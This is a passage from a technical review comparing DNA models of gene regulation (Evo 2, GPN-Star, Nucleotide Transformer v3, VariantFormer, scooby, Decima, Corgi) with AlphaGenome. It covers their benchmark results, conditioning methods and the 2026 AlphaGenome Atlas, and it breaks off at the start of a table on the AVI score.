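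Most of the track data came from bulk tissue and cell lines. The developers used ENCODE, GTEx, FANTOM5 (a collection of CAGE data) and, for contact maps, the 4D Nucleome project. They selected untreated samples from ENCODE and FANTOM5, and averaged experiments of the same type that shared a tissue or cell label. This gave clean tracks for cells at rest but removed most of the contrast between states of the same cell, such as an immune cell before and after it encounters an infection. *Predicting cell type-specific coverage profiles from DNA sequence*, which extends Borzoi to single-cell data, describes the same reliance on bulk samples in earlier models.

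The first AlphaGenome scored well on predicting overall expression levels, but its developers said that predicting differences between cell types, and variant effects that appear only under particular conditions, remained difficult. They named single-cell data as one way to improve the model.

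## Rivals trained on genomes: Evo 2, Nucleotide Transformer v3 and VariantFormer

The first AlphaGenome learned gene regulation from one human and one mouse genome, each paired with thousands of laboratory tracks. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, learned from the DNA of organisms across all of life, without laboratory measurements. Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), from the company InstaDeep, began the same way and then also trained on laboratory tracks. VariantFormer, from the research organisation Biohub, learned from the genomes and measured gene expression of more than 2,000 people. These differences in training data largely determine what each model can predict about a DNA change.

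### Evo 2: predicting the next letter

Evo 2 is a DNA language model that predicts each letter of a sequence from the letters before it. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a February 2025 preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The *Nature* version of the paper followed in March 2026. The project's code page, *Evo 2*, also offers a 20-billion-parameter version that performs about as well as the largest at twice the speed.

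Evo 2's training data, OpenGenome2, contains 8.8 trillion letters from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (the group that includes plants, fungi and animals) and the viruses that infect bacteria. The largest model processed 9.3 trillion letters in training and the smallest 2.4 trillion. For safety, the team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and Evo 2 performs poorly on them, as expected. The collection contains only one human genome, the reference, so Evo 2 learned nothing directly from differences between people.

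The team first trained Evo 2 on stretches of 8,192 letters, chosen mostly from around genes, then lengthened the input in stages to one million. Evo 2 keeps every letter of its input, whereas the first AlphaGenome shortens its input before applying attention. Evo 2's network mixes attention layers with convolutions of several lengths, which need less compute. At a million letters, it runs up to three times as fast as an optimised transformer of the same size. To test the long input, Brixi and colleagues hid a 100-letter sequence in a million random letters, and Evo 2 could retrieve it. Retrieving a sequence from random DNA is much easier than linking a distant enhancer to its gene, so the test doesn't show how much regulatory information Evo 2 draws from far away.

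### What a likelihood score measures

Multiplying the probabilities that Evo 2 gives to each letter in turn yields a probability, or likelihood, for a whole sequence. The variant score compares two such likelihoods:

score = log p(changed sequence) − log p(reference sequence).

Suppose that Evo 2 gives the reference letter a probability of 0.6 at some position and the alternative letter 0.06. The letters before the variant are the same in both sequences, so they cancel out. The letters after it may become harder to predict, and here their joint probability halves. With natural logarithms, the score is

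log(0.06 / 0.6) + log(0.5) = −2.30 − 0.69 = −3.00.

Language models that fill in hidden letters, as NTv3 does, use only the first term and would score this variant −2.30.

A strongly negative score often indicates a harmful change, because natural selection tends to remove such changes. Related species therefore tend to keep the same letter at positions where a change would damage the organism, and a model trained on many genomes learns to expect that letter. The score measures how unusual a change is. The formula uses only DNA, so it gives one number for the whole organism rather than one for each tissue or cell type. A variant that silences a gene in the liver and one that overactivates a different gene in neurons could both score −3. The first AlphaGenome's score for the *APOL4* variant, by contrast, was specific to one gene and one tissue, and its sign gave the direction of the change.

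*BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of DNA models, compared how well models predict DNA letters with how well they predict the effects of mutations. It used data from a reporter assay, in which researchers place a short piece of regulatory DNA beside a test gene and measure how much RNA results. In these sequences, the 20-billion-parameter Evo 2 ranked the original letter first at 55.2% of positions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Yet across 170,292 mutations, its likelihood scores had a correlation of only 0.045 with the measured changes in RNA. CENO, another language model, recovered more of the letters (62.4%), but its correlation was even lower (0.029).

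The test is somewhat harsh because it compares likelihoods with increases and decreases in RNA, and there is no reason to expect a likelihood to indicate the direction of change. But direction is usually among the first things a geneticist wants to know about a regulatory variant.

Arc's researchers had to work around the same gap when they used Evo 2 to design DNA. To obtain sequences with a chosen pattern of open chromatin, they generated candidates with Evo 2 and selected among them with Enformer and Borzoi. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from March 2026, reports that the patterns measured in mouse stem cells closely matched the predictions, with an auROC of 0.92 to 0.95. Designing sequences to be open in one human cell line and closed in another was harder, and four of 24 such sequences showed more than a twofold difference.

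### Evo 2 on disease variants

Likelihood scores do better at telling harmful variants from harmless ones, regardless of tissue. Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 on ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories record whether variants cause disease. For single-letter changes in coding DNA, the two versions of Evo 2 came fourth and fifth, behind the protein models AlphaMissense and ESM-1b and the language model GPN-MSA. For insertions and deletions in coding DNA, which AlphaMissense cannot score, Evo 2 came first. It also came first on non-coding variants of both kinds and on a set of variants with experimentally confirmed effects on splicing. None of these comparisons includes the first AlphaGenome because it did not yet exist.

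Researchers can also train a small classifier on Evo 2's embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses internally to represent a sequence. Brixi and colleagues did this for the breast cancer gene *BRCA1* and reached an auROC of 0.95 on variants not used in training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trained one for the whole genome and reports an auROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar.

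Scores this close to 1 may be misleading. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found that large genomic models look more accurate than they are, because harmful variants are much more common in some parts of the genome than in others. Suppose that most of the harmful non-coding variants in a test lie at splice sites and most of the harmless ones lie deep inside introns. A model that could only tell a splice site from the middle of an intron would score very well, but it would be useless for choosing between two variants in the same intron. In an evaluation on farm animals that Arc Institute describes, Evo 2's auROC fell from 0.921 on a mixture of variant types to 0.844 once the researchers had matched harmful and harmless variants by type.

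Restricting a test to one gene removes much of this advantage. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of variants in *ACVRL1*, a gene behind an inherited bleeding disorder, the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 reached an auROC of 0.797 on 309 labelled variants. On the 39 variants that all the compared tools could score, Evo 2 reached 0.708 and AlphaMissense 0.935. Only 11 of the 39 were harmless, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but AlphaMissense also ranked above Evo 2 on coding variants in ClinVar.

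### GPN-Star: learning from aligned genomes

Evo 2 has to learn which stretches of different genomes correspond. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that receives this information in its input. The input is an alignment, in which software has lined up matching stretches from many species so that each column shows how one human position varies among them. GPN-Star predicts hidden letters from the neighbouring letters and the other species, taking into account how closely the species are related. Some mutations are rare only because the chemistry of DNA seldom produces them, so the developers also correct each score for the background mutation rate.

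GPN-Star has 200 million parameters and trained for several days on eight graphics processors, whereas Evo 2 needed more than 2,000 processors for several months. GPN-Star still outperformed Evo 2, Enformer, Borzoi and the first AlphaGenome at identifying non-coding disease variants from two curated databases. It also came first at separating fine-mapped non-coding GWAS variants from controls across 83 traits, a test on which the sequence-to-function models did moderately well and Evo 2 did poorly.

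The disease test somewhat favours GPN-Star, because the model measures natural selection and the test's controls are common human variants, which selection has evidently tolerated. The GWAS result is stronger evidence because fine-mapping does not choose controls this way. On disease variants, GPN-Star's lead over the sequence-to-function models was largest in distant enhancers, where the first AlphaGenome underestimates effects. GPN-Star can detect selection on an enhancer without identifying the gene that the enhancer controls.

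Ye and colleagues call GPN-Star "intrinsically tissue agnostic". They tried to add tissue information by keeping only high-scoring variants near genes or regulatory elements active in the relevant tissue. This helped for most tissues but did not consistently beat the score alone. Still, in all seven tissues tested, the variants GPN-Star selected accounted for more of the heritability of related traits than those selected by Enformer or Borzoi. The model needs an alignment for every position it scores, so it is poorly suited to insertions, deletions and larger rearrangements.

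### Nucleotide Transformer v3: sequence first, tracks second

NTv3 combines a language model and a sequence-to-function model in one network. Boshar, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale*, first trained it to fill in hidden DNA letters, using 9 trillion letters from Evo 2's collection. They then trained it on about 16,000 functional tracks and gene annotations from 24 animal and plant species, while continuing the hidden-letter training. The first AlphaGenome had about 7,000 tracks from two species. NTv3 takes in up to a million letters and makes predictions for single letters. Its network is built much like AlphaGenome's.

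NTv3 outputs probabilities for hidden DNA letters, functional tracks such as accessibility and expression, annotations such as exon boundaries, and new DNA sequences. InstaDeep's *Modelling the Genome with NTv3* (2026) presents this range as the main advance, because earlier models offered these abilities separately. NTv3's track predictions are specific to a tissue or cell type, unlike Evo 2's likelihoods.

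The second stage of training, on tracks, made the 650-million-parameter version worse at filling in a single hidden letter. When Bjerregaard and colleagues hid one letter at a time, its accuracy fell from 55% before this stage to 29% after it. Its error rose to 2.2 bits per letter, worse than the 2 bits from giving all four letters equal odds. When the team also hid 12% of the surrounding letters, which should make the task harder, the error fell to 1.375 bits, the lowest of any model in the comparison.

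The likely explanation is that NTv3 was trained on complete sequences to predict tracks and on partly hidden ones to predict letters, so it handles a sequence with a single gap as a track-prediction task. The team supported this by adding one fixed correction to the network's internal values, which brought accuracy back to 56% with only one letter hidden. The second stage had therefore made the sequence knowledge harder to reach without erasing it. Likelihood scores from NTv3 will be close to worthless unless the user hides extra letters.

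### Head-to-head results in BEND 2.0

Comparing the versions of NTv3 from before and after its training on tracks shows what laboratory data add to a language model. BEND 2.0 includes both versions, along with Evo 2, Enformer and the first AlphaGenome. For most tasks, Bjerregaard and colleagues left each model unchanged and fitted a simple linear formula, called a readout, to predict the experimental results from its embeddings. They tested the readout on genes or regulatory elements not used in the fitting. In the table, the first task uses the models' own letter probabilities, and the others use readouts.

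| Task | Measure | Evo 2 (20B) | NTv3 before tracks | NTv3 after tracks | First AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a hidden letter | Bits, lower is better | 1.388 | 1.447 | 1.375 | Not applicable |
| Effects of mutations on splicing | Spearman correlation | 0.367 | 0.187 | 0.564 | 0.650 |
| Difference in a mutation's effect between two cell lines | Spearman correlation | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.256 | 0.402 |
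| Identifying a tissue from predicted expression | Correct, of 51 tissues | 21.6% | 7.8% | 56.9% | 64.7% |
| Change in a mutation's effect when a nearby letter differs | Spearman correlation | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.187 | 0.269 |
| Finding a mutation that reproduces a given effect | Percentile rank, lower is better | 43.5 | 50.4 | 30.0 | 25.7 |
| Raising activity in one cell line only | Utility, where no edit scores 0 | −0.350 | −0.061 | 0.287 | 0.515 |
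| Choosing enhancers for two or three of 12 cell types | Gain over random choice, log2 | 0.275 | 0.368 | 0.568 | 0.833 |

Training on tracks improved NTv3 on every task that involves a measured function, usually by a wide margin. Before that training, the 650-million-parameter version did worse on splicing than a regression on counts of short letter patterns, which scored 0.318. Afterwards, it was closer to AlphaGenome than to Evo 2 on most of the functional tasks. So a language model learns little about tissues and cell types from genomes alone, even from trillions of letters. Evo 2's embeddings do contain some of this information. A readout trained on measured expression used them to identify the right tissue 21.6% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, but Evo 2's likelihood score uses no expression data.

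The first AlphaGenome led on all seven functional tasks, but the tests were not equally fair to its rivals. The tissue data come from GTEx, which AlphaGenome was partly trained on, and Bjerregaard and colleagues warn that the underlying model may still have seen genes that were kept out of the readout. The reporter and splicing tests use short inserts, which the team padded with blank letters to reach AlphaGenome's minimum input, so they don't measure the benefit of a long context. On another task, predicting how well gene-editing tools work at different places in the genome, the difference between AlphaGenome and NTv3 was too small to distinguish from chance.

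SpliceAI, from 2019, was better than either of them at predicting splicing, reaching 0.674 on the same mutations with its original outputs. Repeat measurements agreed with each other at 0.809. The test covers 590,104 mutations in 466 genes, so it is much broader than the *MFASS* assay, on which Pangolin had also beaten AlphaGenome.

Every model had difficulty predicting how a mutation's effect differs between cells. In the reporter data, AlphaGenome's own tracks correlated at 0.532 with a mutation's average effect in a liver cancer line and a leukaemia line, but at 0.398 with the difference between the two. The figures for NTv3 were 0.492 and 0.256. Much of what either model predicts about a mutation is therefore common to both lines, even though they come from very different tissues.

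The design tasks show how useful these correlations are to a laboratory. In one, the models were given a natural variant and had to choose, from nearly 600 candidates, another mutation in the same regulatory element with the same effect. AlphaGenome's top ten choices included a match for 62% of targets, compared with 59% for NTv3 and 38% for random choice. When the aim was to find enhancers active in two or three cell types and inactive in the rest, even AlphaGenome's choices had a negative average utility, meaning that unwanted activity outweighed the weakest wanted activity. Selecting from the same list by experimental measurements gave far better enhancers, so good candidates were available.

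Language models and sequence-to-function models are better at different tasks. GPN-Star has the better record at ranking non-coding variants by how likely they are to affect a disease or trait, and Evo 2's likelihoods remain useful for insertions and deletions that alignment-based models handle badly. Predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene expression, in which tissue, or how it alters splicing requires a model trained on laboratory measurements. Researchers could sensibly use both kinds of model, since evolutionary constraint and predicted molecular effects are largely separate evidence.

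### Differences between people

All the models discussed so far score one change at a time against a reference sequence. A person carries millions of variants, often several near the same gene, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. BEND 2.0 includes splicing data on single and double mutations that can test for this difference. NTv3's predictions correlated at 0.500 with the effects of double mutations, but at only 0.046 with what remained after subtracting the two single effects. Repeat measurements of that remainder correlated at 0.171, so noise in the data partly explains the low score.

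In 2023, two groups found a more basic problem when they tested sequence-to-function models on people's own genomes. Sasse and colleagues tested Enformer on the DNA of 839 people with gene expression data from the brain. Huang and colleagues tested four models, including Enformer, on several hundred people with expression data from blood-derived cells. The models could predict which genes are more active than others, but they explained little of the variation in a gene's activity from person to person. For many genes, they predicted higher expression in the people who had less.

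A small error in one variant's effect is enough to cause this. For example, people with zero, one or two copies of a variant might have 100, 110 and 120 units of a gene's RNA, while a model predicts 100, 98 and 96. Every prediction is within 20% of the true value, and the error would hardly show in a comparison across thousands of genes, because activity varies so much more from gene to gene. But across people, the correlation between predicted and true values is −1. Training on the reference genome alone does little to correct such an error.

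VariantFormer's developers addressed this by training it on data from individual people. Biohub's *Genomics research for all* describes 21,000 RNA samples from 2,330 donors, each paired with the donor's complete genome and together covering 54 tissues and seven cell lines. The model, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, takes in a gene and its surrounding promoters and enhancers, with the person's own variants in place, and predicts how active the gene is in each tissue. Because the training data include many versions of the same gene, the model can learn how variants act in combination and against different ancestral backgrounds.

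The older way to predict expression from a person's DNA is to fit a separate regression for each gene, with a weight for each known variant nearby. These models cannot use variants that have no weight, which rules out most rare ones. VariantFormer reads the sequence itself, so it can in principle handle any variant. Biohub reports that VariantFormer improved on these older models by 2.2% for protein-coding genes and 16% for other genes, and on Enformer by 3.9% and 7.3%. For protein-coding genes, which are of most medical interest, these are modest gains over simple regressions and a model from 2021. The comparison does not include Borzoi or AlphaGenome.

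Biohub also reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 in cancer cell lines, which carry many mutations, against 0.55 to 0.75 for other DNA models. Correlations that high were probably calculated across the genes within each cell line. If so, they mostly measure how well a model tells active genes from inactive ones, which is an easier problem.

In another test, the developers replaced the high-risk version of the Alzheimer's gene *APOE* with a protective version in patients' genome sequences, and a risk score built on VariantFormer's predictions fell, as it should. This is weak evidence that the model captures gene regulation, because the versions of *APOE* encode different proteins. A score fitted to Alzheimer's patients could reflect the link between *APOE* and the disease even if the model predicted expression incorrectly.

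Researchers don't yet know whether training on people's genomes teaches a model general rules of gene regulation or only facts about particular genes. Bjerregaard and colleagues fitted simple linear models to the DNA of 729 people and the expression of 557 genes on chromosome 22. They then tested the models on new people. Using a person's own DNA instead of someone else's raised the correlation between predicted and measured expression by 0.062 at genes the models had trained on, but by practically zero in regions of the genome they had not trained on. A large network such as VariantFormer may well do better, since a linear model can hardly learn general rules of regulation. Only a gain on genes that VariantFormer had not trained on would show this, and Biohub's percentages do not separate those genes from the ones it had trained on.

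VariantFormer also has a narrower output than the sequence-to-function models. It predicts a gene's overall expression but not the splicing of its RNA or the chromatin around it, so a geneticist can use it to predict that a person's gene is less active but not to identify which step failed. Its expression data come from bulk samples, so it makes predictions for whole tissues, such as the frontal cortex, but not for the cell types within them.

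## Models of single cells and chosen cell types before AlphaGenome 2

VariantFormer could predict a gene's activity in the frontal cortex but not in any one type of cell there, and most of the first AlphaGenome's tracks had the same limit. Several groups had already tried to make predictions for individual cell types, using two approaches that AlphaGenome 2 combines. Some trained their models on single-cell data, while others used conditioning, which gives the model a description of the cell as a second input alongside the DNA.

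### Scooby: one decoder for every cell

Hingerl, Martens and colleagues (2025) adapted Borzoi to build *scooby*, which predicts the RNA and open chromatin of a single cell. An earlier model, seq2cells, added a separate output for each cell to Enformer, so the number of weights grows with the number of cells, and the outputs for similar cells cannot share information. When the scooby team tried seq2cells on a dataset of more than a million cells, they could train it on only 100,000.

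Scooby uses one decoder for all cells. A separate program summarises each cell's RNA and accessibility measurements as an embedding, a short list of numbers that is similar for similar cells. Borzoi's network turns the DNA into a set of features for each 32-letter bin. The decoder combines these features with the cell's embedding to predict how much RNA and how much open chromatin that cell has in each bin. Hingerl and colleagues also fine-tuned Borzoi's layers using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. This takes less computation than retraining all the weights.

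Scooby's training data came from 63,683 bone marrow cells, each with both RNA and accessibility measurements. Data from one cell are so sparse that even a good prediction matches them poorly. Scooby's predicted RNA profiles had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured profiles of individual cells, though the pseudobulk for the right cell type had a lower one, 0.09. When the team compared the predictions with the average of each cell's 100 nearest neighbours, which is much less noisy, the correlations rose to 0.63 for RNA and 0.70 for accessibility.

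For scooby's predictions pooled by cell type, the correlation across held-out genes averaged 0.86. It was 0.54 after the averages for each gene and each cell type were subtracted, leaving only the differences between cell types. On the genes that both models had kept out of training, seq2cells scored 0.43 on these differences and scooby 0.55. When only scooby's decoder was trained and Borzoi's layers were left unchanged, instead of fine-tuning the whole network, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

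Because scooby takes each cell as a list of numbers, called an embedding, it can also make predictions for cells it was not trained on. Hingerl and colleagues retrained the model without normoblasts, a late stage in red blood cell development. When given normoblast embeddings, the retrained model predicted gene expression in these cells with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the model trained on them. However, the bone marrow data still included closely related cells, and the team does not expect scooby to work on drastically different cell types.

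To test scooby's predictions of variant effects, the team trained another copy of it on OneK1K, a collection of over a million blood cells from 982 people. On eQTLs from GTEx whole blood, the predicted effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the observed ones, slightly below Borzoi's 0.47. On eQTLs mapped separately in each blood cell type, scooby did significantly better than Borzoi. It was also better at picking out the cell types in which a variant acts, and beat two simple methods that rank cell types by the target gene's expression or by the accessibility of the DNA nearest the variant.

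For about three-quarters of the 908 GTEx variants, scooby predicted practically no change in expression (less than 3.5%). For the other 226, the correlation was 0.78 and the predicted direction was right 92% of the time. Borzoi showed the same pattern. For both models, as for the first AlphaGenome, a clear predicted effect is therefore much more informative than a prediction of no effect.

### Decima: thousands of pseudobulks

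Decima, from the biotechnology company Genentech, is also a fine-tuned version of Borzoi, but it predicts expression in pooled groups of cells, called pseudobulks, instead of single cells. Lal, Karollus and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding sequence determinants of gene expression in diverse cellular and disease states*, trained it on RNA data from more than 22 million cells. They pooled the data into one pseudobulk for each combination of cell type, tissue, disease and study, so macrophages from a healthy lung and a diseased one have separate profiles. Genentech's *decima-data* lists 8,856 pseudobulks and 18,457 genes, or about 163 million expression values.

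The model takes the DNA around a gene and predicts that gene's expression in every pseudobulk at once. It gives one number per gene and pseudobulk, and does not predict chromatin data or profiles along the DNA. A similar project, *Predicting cell type-specific coverage profiles from DNA sequence*, kept Borzoi's RNA profiles as the output and trained on three single-cell atlases of human and mouse tissues, again pooled by cell type.

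Lal and colleagues report that Decima predicts the cell-type-specific expression of genes it was not trained on. According to RNA-Seq Blog, they tested it on 1,811 such genes, measuring how well it ranked the genes within each pseudobulk and how well it ranked the pseudobulks for each gene. The second measure is the better test of cell-type specificity, because a model can't do well on it by predicting the same value for a gene in every pseudobulk. The team also used Decima to predict variant effects in particular cell types and to design regulatory DNA for a chosen cell type.

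Decima covers diseased tissue, which the first AlphaGenome's training data mostly left out. But like Borzoi, it can predict only a fixed set of outputs, in this case the 8,856 pseudobulks.

### Corgi and other models that take a description of the cell

A conditioned model needs a description of the cell that researchers can obtain for many cell types and that carries enough information about gene regulation. Enformer Celltyping, which is built on Enformer, uses chromatin accessibility as this description. It predicts histone marks from accessibility and DNA, including in cell types outside its training data (Murphy, Beardall and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting cell type-specific epigenomic profiles accounting for distal genetic effects*). EpiBERT also uses accessibility (Javed, 2025, *A multi-modal transformer for cell type-agnostic regulatory predictions*).

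Chromatin accessibility describes a cell in detail, but fewer samples have accessibility data than RNA data. EpiGePT therefore uses the RNA levels of 711 transcription factors. It scans the DNA for these factors' known motifs and combines the matches with each factor's expression level in the cell, so it depends on the catalogue of known motifs.

Corgi, from the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics, removes that restriction. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (Aksu and Vingron, 2026) describes each cell by the expression of 2,891 regulator genes, which encode transcription factors, their cofactors, chromatin-modifying proteins and RNA-binding proteins. Corgi uses these expression levels and about 524,000 letters of DNA to predict the results of 16 kinds of assay in 64-letter bins. The assays include RNA-seq, accessibility, DNA methylation and nine histone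 marks.

The list of regulators and the DNA have different shapes, because the list applies to the whole cell while the DNA features vary from position to position. Corgi joins them by a method called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). A small network converts the regulator levels into a scale and an offset for each feature, and the model applies them at every position:

new feature = scale × old feature + offset.

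Aksu and Vingron chose the multiplication because a product is zero if either part is zero, just as a regulatory element fails if the DNA lacks the right motif or the cell lacks the matching factor.

Corgi was trained on 488 human samples, with a strict standard for what counted as a new cell type. All samples were first grouped by regulator expression. Whole groups were then held out for testing, and any similar samples left in the training set were removed. With liver in the test set, for example, no liver cells of any kind could stay in training.

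When both the cell type and the stretch of DNA were new, Corgi's predictions correlated with measurements at 0.76 for DNase-seq, 0.69 for RNA-seq and 0.93 for methylation. The correlation for gene-level expression was 0.86, but it dropped to 0.32 when Aksu and Vingron subtracted each gene's average across samples. As with Borzoi, most of the high score came from predicting which genes are active in general.

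In a comparison on five tissues, Corgi averaged 0.43 across all tracks and EpiGePT averaged 0.22, even though EpiGePT was trained on all five tissues and Corgi on only two.

### Filling in assays that nobody has run

Laboratories have tested only a fraction of the possible combinations of cell type and assay, and Borzoi and the first AlphaGenome have no output for the rest. But Corgi has outputs for each kind of assay and uses them for every cell.

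Corgi can predict data missing from a sample, which geneticists call imputation. For example, a rare cell type may have RNA-seq data but no H3K27ac data, because the H3K27ac assay needs more cells than a patient sample contains. Corgi has learned from other samples how DNA and regulators together relate to H3K27ac, so a researcher can enter the regulator levels from the RNA-seq data and the model predicts the missing H3K27ac track.

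Aksu and Vingron built a second version, Corgi+, for imputation. It also receives the measured RNA profile of the region and the average signal of each assay across the training samples. That average is a hard baseline to beat. In human embryonic stem cells, the average DNase-seq signal of other cells had a correlation of 0.846 with the real data, compared with 0.875 for Corgi+.

A more useful test is whether the model predicts where the new cell type differs from the average. For these differences, measured as log fold changes, Corgi+ achieved a correlation of 0.474 in the stem cells. Its median correlation across 14 test samples varied by assay and was at most 0.481. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for a little under a quarter of the variance, so an imputed track is a reasonable guess about a new cell type but a poor substitute for the experiment. On 11 of 12 assays, Corgi+ still did better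 than both EpiGePT and Avocado, an imputation model that does not use the DNA sequence.

Aksu and Vingron also trained an imputation model without the regulator levels. It still received the local RNA profile, but it did worse on 10 of the 12 assays than the version with regulator levels. The regulator levels therefore added information about the cell that the local RNA profile did not provide.

The regulators entered into Corgi also affected its variant predictions. Its predicted effects correlated with fine-mapped eQTL effects in five tissues it had not trained on, including liver and testis. The correlations fell when the researchers entered the regulators of a leukaemia cell line instead. Imputed histone marks were more reliable than predicted RNA for variants far from the gene, so combining the two gave better results over a range of distances.

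Lowering one regulator's level in Corgi's input to simulate switching off its gene hardly changed the model's predictions. That regulator is only one of 2,891 in the input, and switching it off in a real cell also changes many of the others, which the simulation leaves unchanged.

### Early and late conditioning

Conditioned models differ in where the description of the cell enters the network. In late conditioning, the network processes the DNA in the same way for every cell, and the description affects only the last steps. Scooby works this way. Its fine-tuning changes Borzoi's sequence features, but the changed features are the same for every cell in the dataset. In early conditioning, the description also affects the layers that form the features.

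Suppose an enhancer contains a motif for factor A with a strength of 5 and a motif for factor B with a strength of 3. The network combines them into one feature, "activator site", by keeping the larger value, 5. The cell of interest contains factor B but not factor A, so the enhancer's true activity is 3, and a variant that destroys motif B reduces it to 0.

| Cell with factor B only | Reference sequence | Motif B destroyed |
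|---|---|---|
| True activity | 3 | 0 |
| Late conditioning | 0.6 × max(5, 3) = 3 | 0.6 × max(5, 0) = 3 |
| Early conditioning | max(0 × 5, 1 × 3) = 3 | max(0 × 5, 1 × 0) = 0 |

With late conditioning, the model can learn to multiply the finished feature by 0.6 in this cell, which makes its prediction for the reference sequence exactly right. But the feature still holds the value of motif A, which the cell cannot use. The model predicts no effect from the variant, and no other weight would help, because the feature is 5 with or without motif B. A model can therefore predict tracks well and still get cell-specific variant effects wrong. With early conditioning, the model sets motif A to zero before combining the two motifs.

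A real network has thousands of features and could keep the two motifs separate to the end, so late conditioning would be enough. But it would have to preserve every distinction that matters in any cell type while compressing the DNA into far fewer positions. Distant enhancers pose the same problem, because the attention layers in a late-conditioned model combine a promoter with its enhancers before the model has any information about the cell.

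Corgi has FiLM layers in its convolutional and transformer blocks, so early conditioning predates AlphaGenome 2. The best evidence that early conditioning helps comes from AlphaGenome 2's developers, who trained versions of their model with the conditioning in different places. According to *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of their technical report, conditioning only the output layers or the decoder gave almost no improvement over a model with no conditioning. Most of the gain came from conditioning the transformer and the encoder.

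Hingerl and colleagues had found something similar when they compared scooby with a model that differed mainly in having a separate output for each cell type's pseudobulk. Scooby's cell-type accuracy was equal or slightly better, so its decoder added single-cell detail without reducing accuracy, but did little to improve predictions of how cell types differ.

### Whether these models improved on Borzoi

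Gayoso and colleagues argue that nobody had shown that single-cell training or conditioning alone substantially improves cell-type specificity or variant effect prediction over models such as Borzoi and the first AlphaGenome. The earlier papers' comparisons with Borzoi mostly support this.

| Test | Newer model | Borzoi |
|---|---|---|
| Expression across genes, by cell type | 0.86 (scooby) | 0.86, on bulk data |
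| Effects of eQTLs in whole blood | 0.45 (scooby) | 0.47 |
| Expression across genes, 30 matched samples | 0.84 (Corgi) | 0.87 |
| Differences in expression between those samples | 0.42 (Corgi) | 0.47 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. For example, Scooby's 0.54 for differences between cell types comes from bone marrow cells, so it can't be compared with Borzoi's 0.47 in the last row. Borzoi itself scored 0.58 on its own developers' test.

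The comparison with Corgi was also somewhat uneven. Borzoi's predictions were the average of four trained networks, and its training data included mouse DNA and transcription factor binding, most of which Corgi's design could not use. Aksu and Vingron also lacked the computing power to tune Corgi's settings. Corgi's small deficit is therefore not evidence that conditioning does harm. But Corgi had cell information throughout much of its network and still did not outperform Borzoi, which suggests that early conditioning needs more or better data to improve predictions.

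The main evidence against Gayoso and colleagues' judgement is Scooby's significant improvement in predicting variant effects within cell types on the OneK1K eQTLs. But some of that gain probably came from better-matched data, because Scooby was trained on RNA from the same blood cells, while Borzoi had to use the closest tracks in its catalogue. Decima's success on unseen genes isn't evidence either way, because Borzoi can predict unseen genes too.

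Neither Hingerl and colleagues nor Aksu and Vingron compared their models with the first AlphaGenome, so the judgement about that model rests on a lack of evidence. In their review, Nagai and colleagues found inconsistency across cellular contexts, which is consistent with that judgement. Alan Murphy, who co-wrote the review, had helped to build Enformer Celltyping.

Gayoso and colleagues tested AlphaGenome 2 against two specialised single-cell models. They describe one as trained on single-cell data and conditioned on the cell, which fits scooby, and the other as trained on single-cell data but not conditioned on the cell, which fits Decima. Alexander Karollus co-wrote the scooby, Decima and AlphaGenome 2 papers.

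Researchers have also fine-tuned the first AlphaGenome on single-cell data for comparison, and their method can change the result. *MUSS* (2026), a paper on another single-cell model, fits Borzoi and the first AlphaGenome to new data by training a prediction layer on top of their sequence encoders. Scooby's score fell from 0.54 to 0.50 without fine-tuning of its deeper layers, which suggests that training only a prediction layer understates what the older models can do. *MUSS* also tests this layer on cell types it was never fitted to. That test measures the limits of a model with a fixed set of cell types more than the quality of its sequence features.

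## The AlphaGenome Atlas and outside tests of the first model, 2026

Many geneticists used the first AlphaGenome as Google DeepMind had released it. SiliconANGLE reports that about 9,000 people had used its programming interface by the time the company published a ready-made set of predictions in September 2026. These users had to write code, choose among thousands of tracks and decide how large a score had to be to be meaningful. They also had to judge how far to trust the model on problems that its published benchmarks hardly covered. In *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026) name several of these problems, including complex DNA changes, the combined effects of many variants in one person's genome, and distant elements that researchers have disrupted in the laboratory.

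### Nine billion precomputed predictions

Each of the roughly three billion letters in the human genome can change to any of three others, which makes about nine billion possible single-letter changes. Google DeepMind ran the first AlphaGenome on all of them and released the results on 8 September 2026 as the AlphaGenome Atlas. The dataset is one petabyte (a million gigabytes), more than 30 times the size of the company's AlphaFold Database of protein structures, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). It also covers more than 100 million known insertions and deletions, according to a detailed review of the Atlas paper by Switzerland Omics (2026).

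An average variant has about 27,000 predictions, over four times the number of human tracks in the model. This is partly because the software scores RNA separately for each nearby gene, and partly because about 12,000 of the predictions are "active-allele" scores, which record the signal strength for whichever DNA letter produces the stronger signal. These scores help users distinguish a change in an active enhancer from one in silent DNA.

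The AlphaGenome Atlas lets geneticists look up the first AlphaGenome's predictions for a variant on a website, without running the model. This makes the predictions easier to obtain but no more accurate. The Atlas also maps more than 2,500 recurring motifs across the genome. Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute used it to distinguish transcription factors that only change how open the DNA is from those that can also turn genes on or off.

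### How the AVI score works

Because 27,000 numbers per variant are too many to read, the Atlas also summarizes each variant in a single AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. A separate, much smaller network calculates this score from 18 inputs, which Switzerland Omics lists.

| Source of the inputs | Number | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
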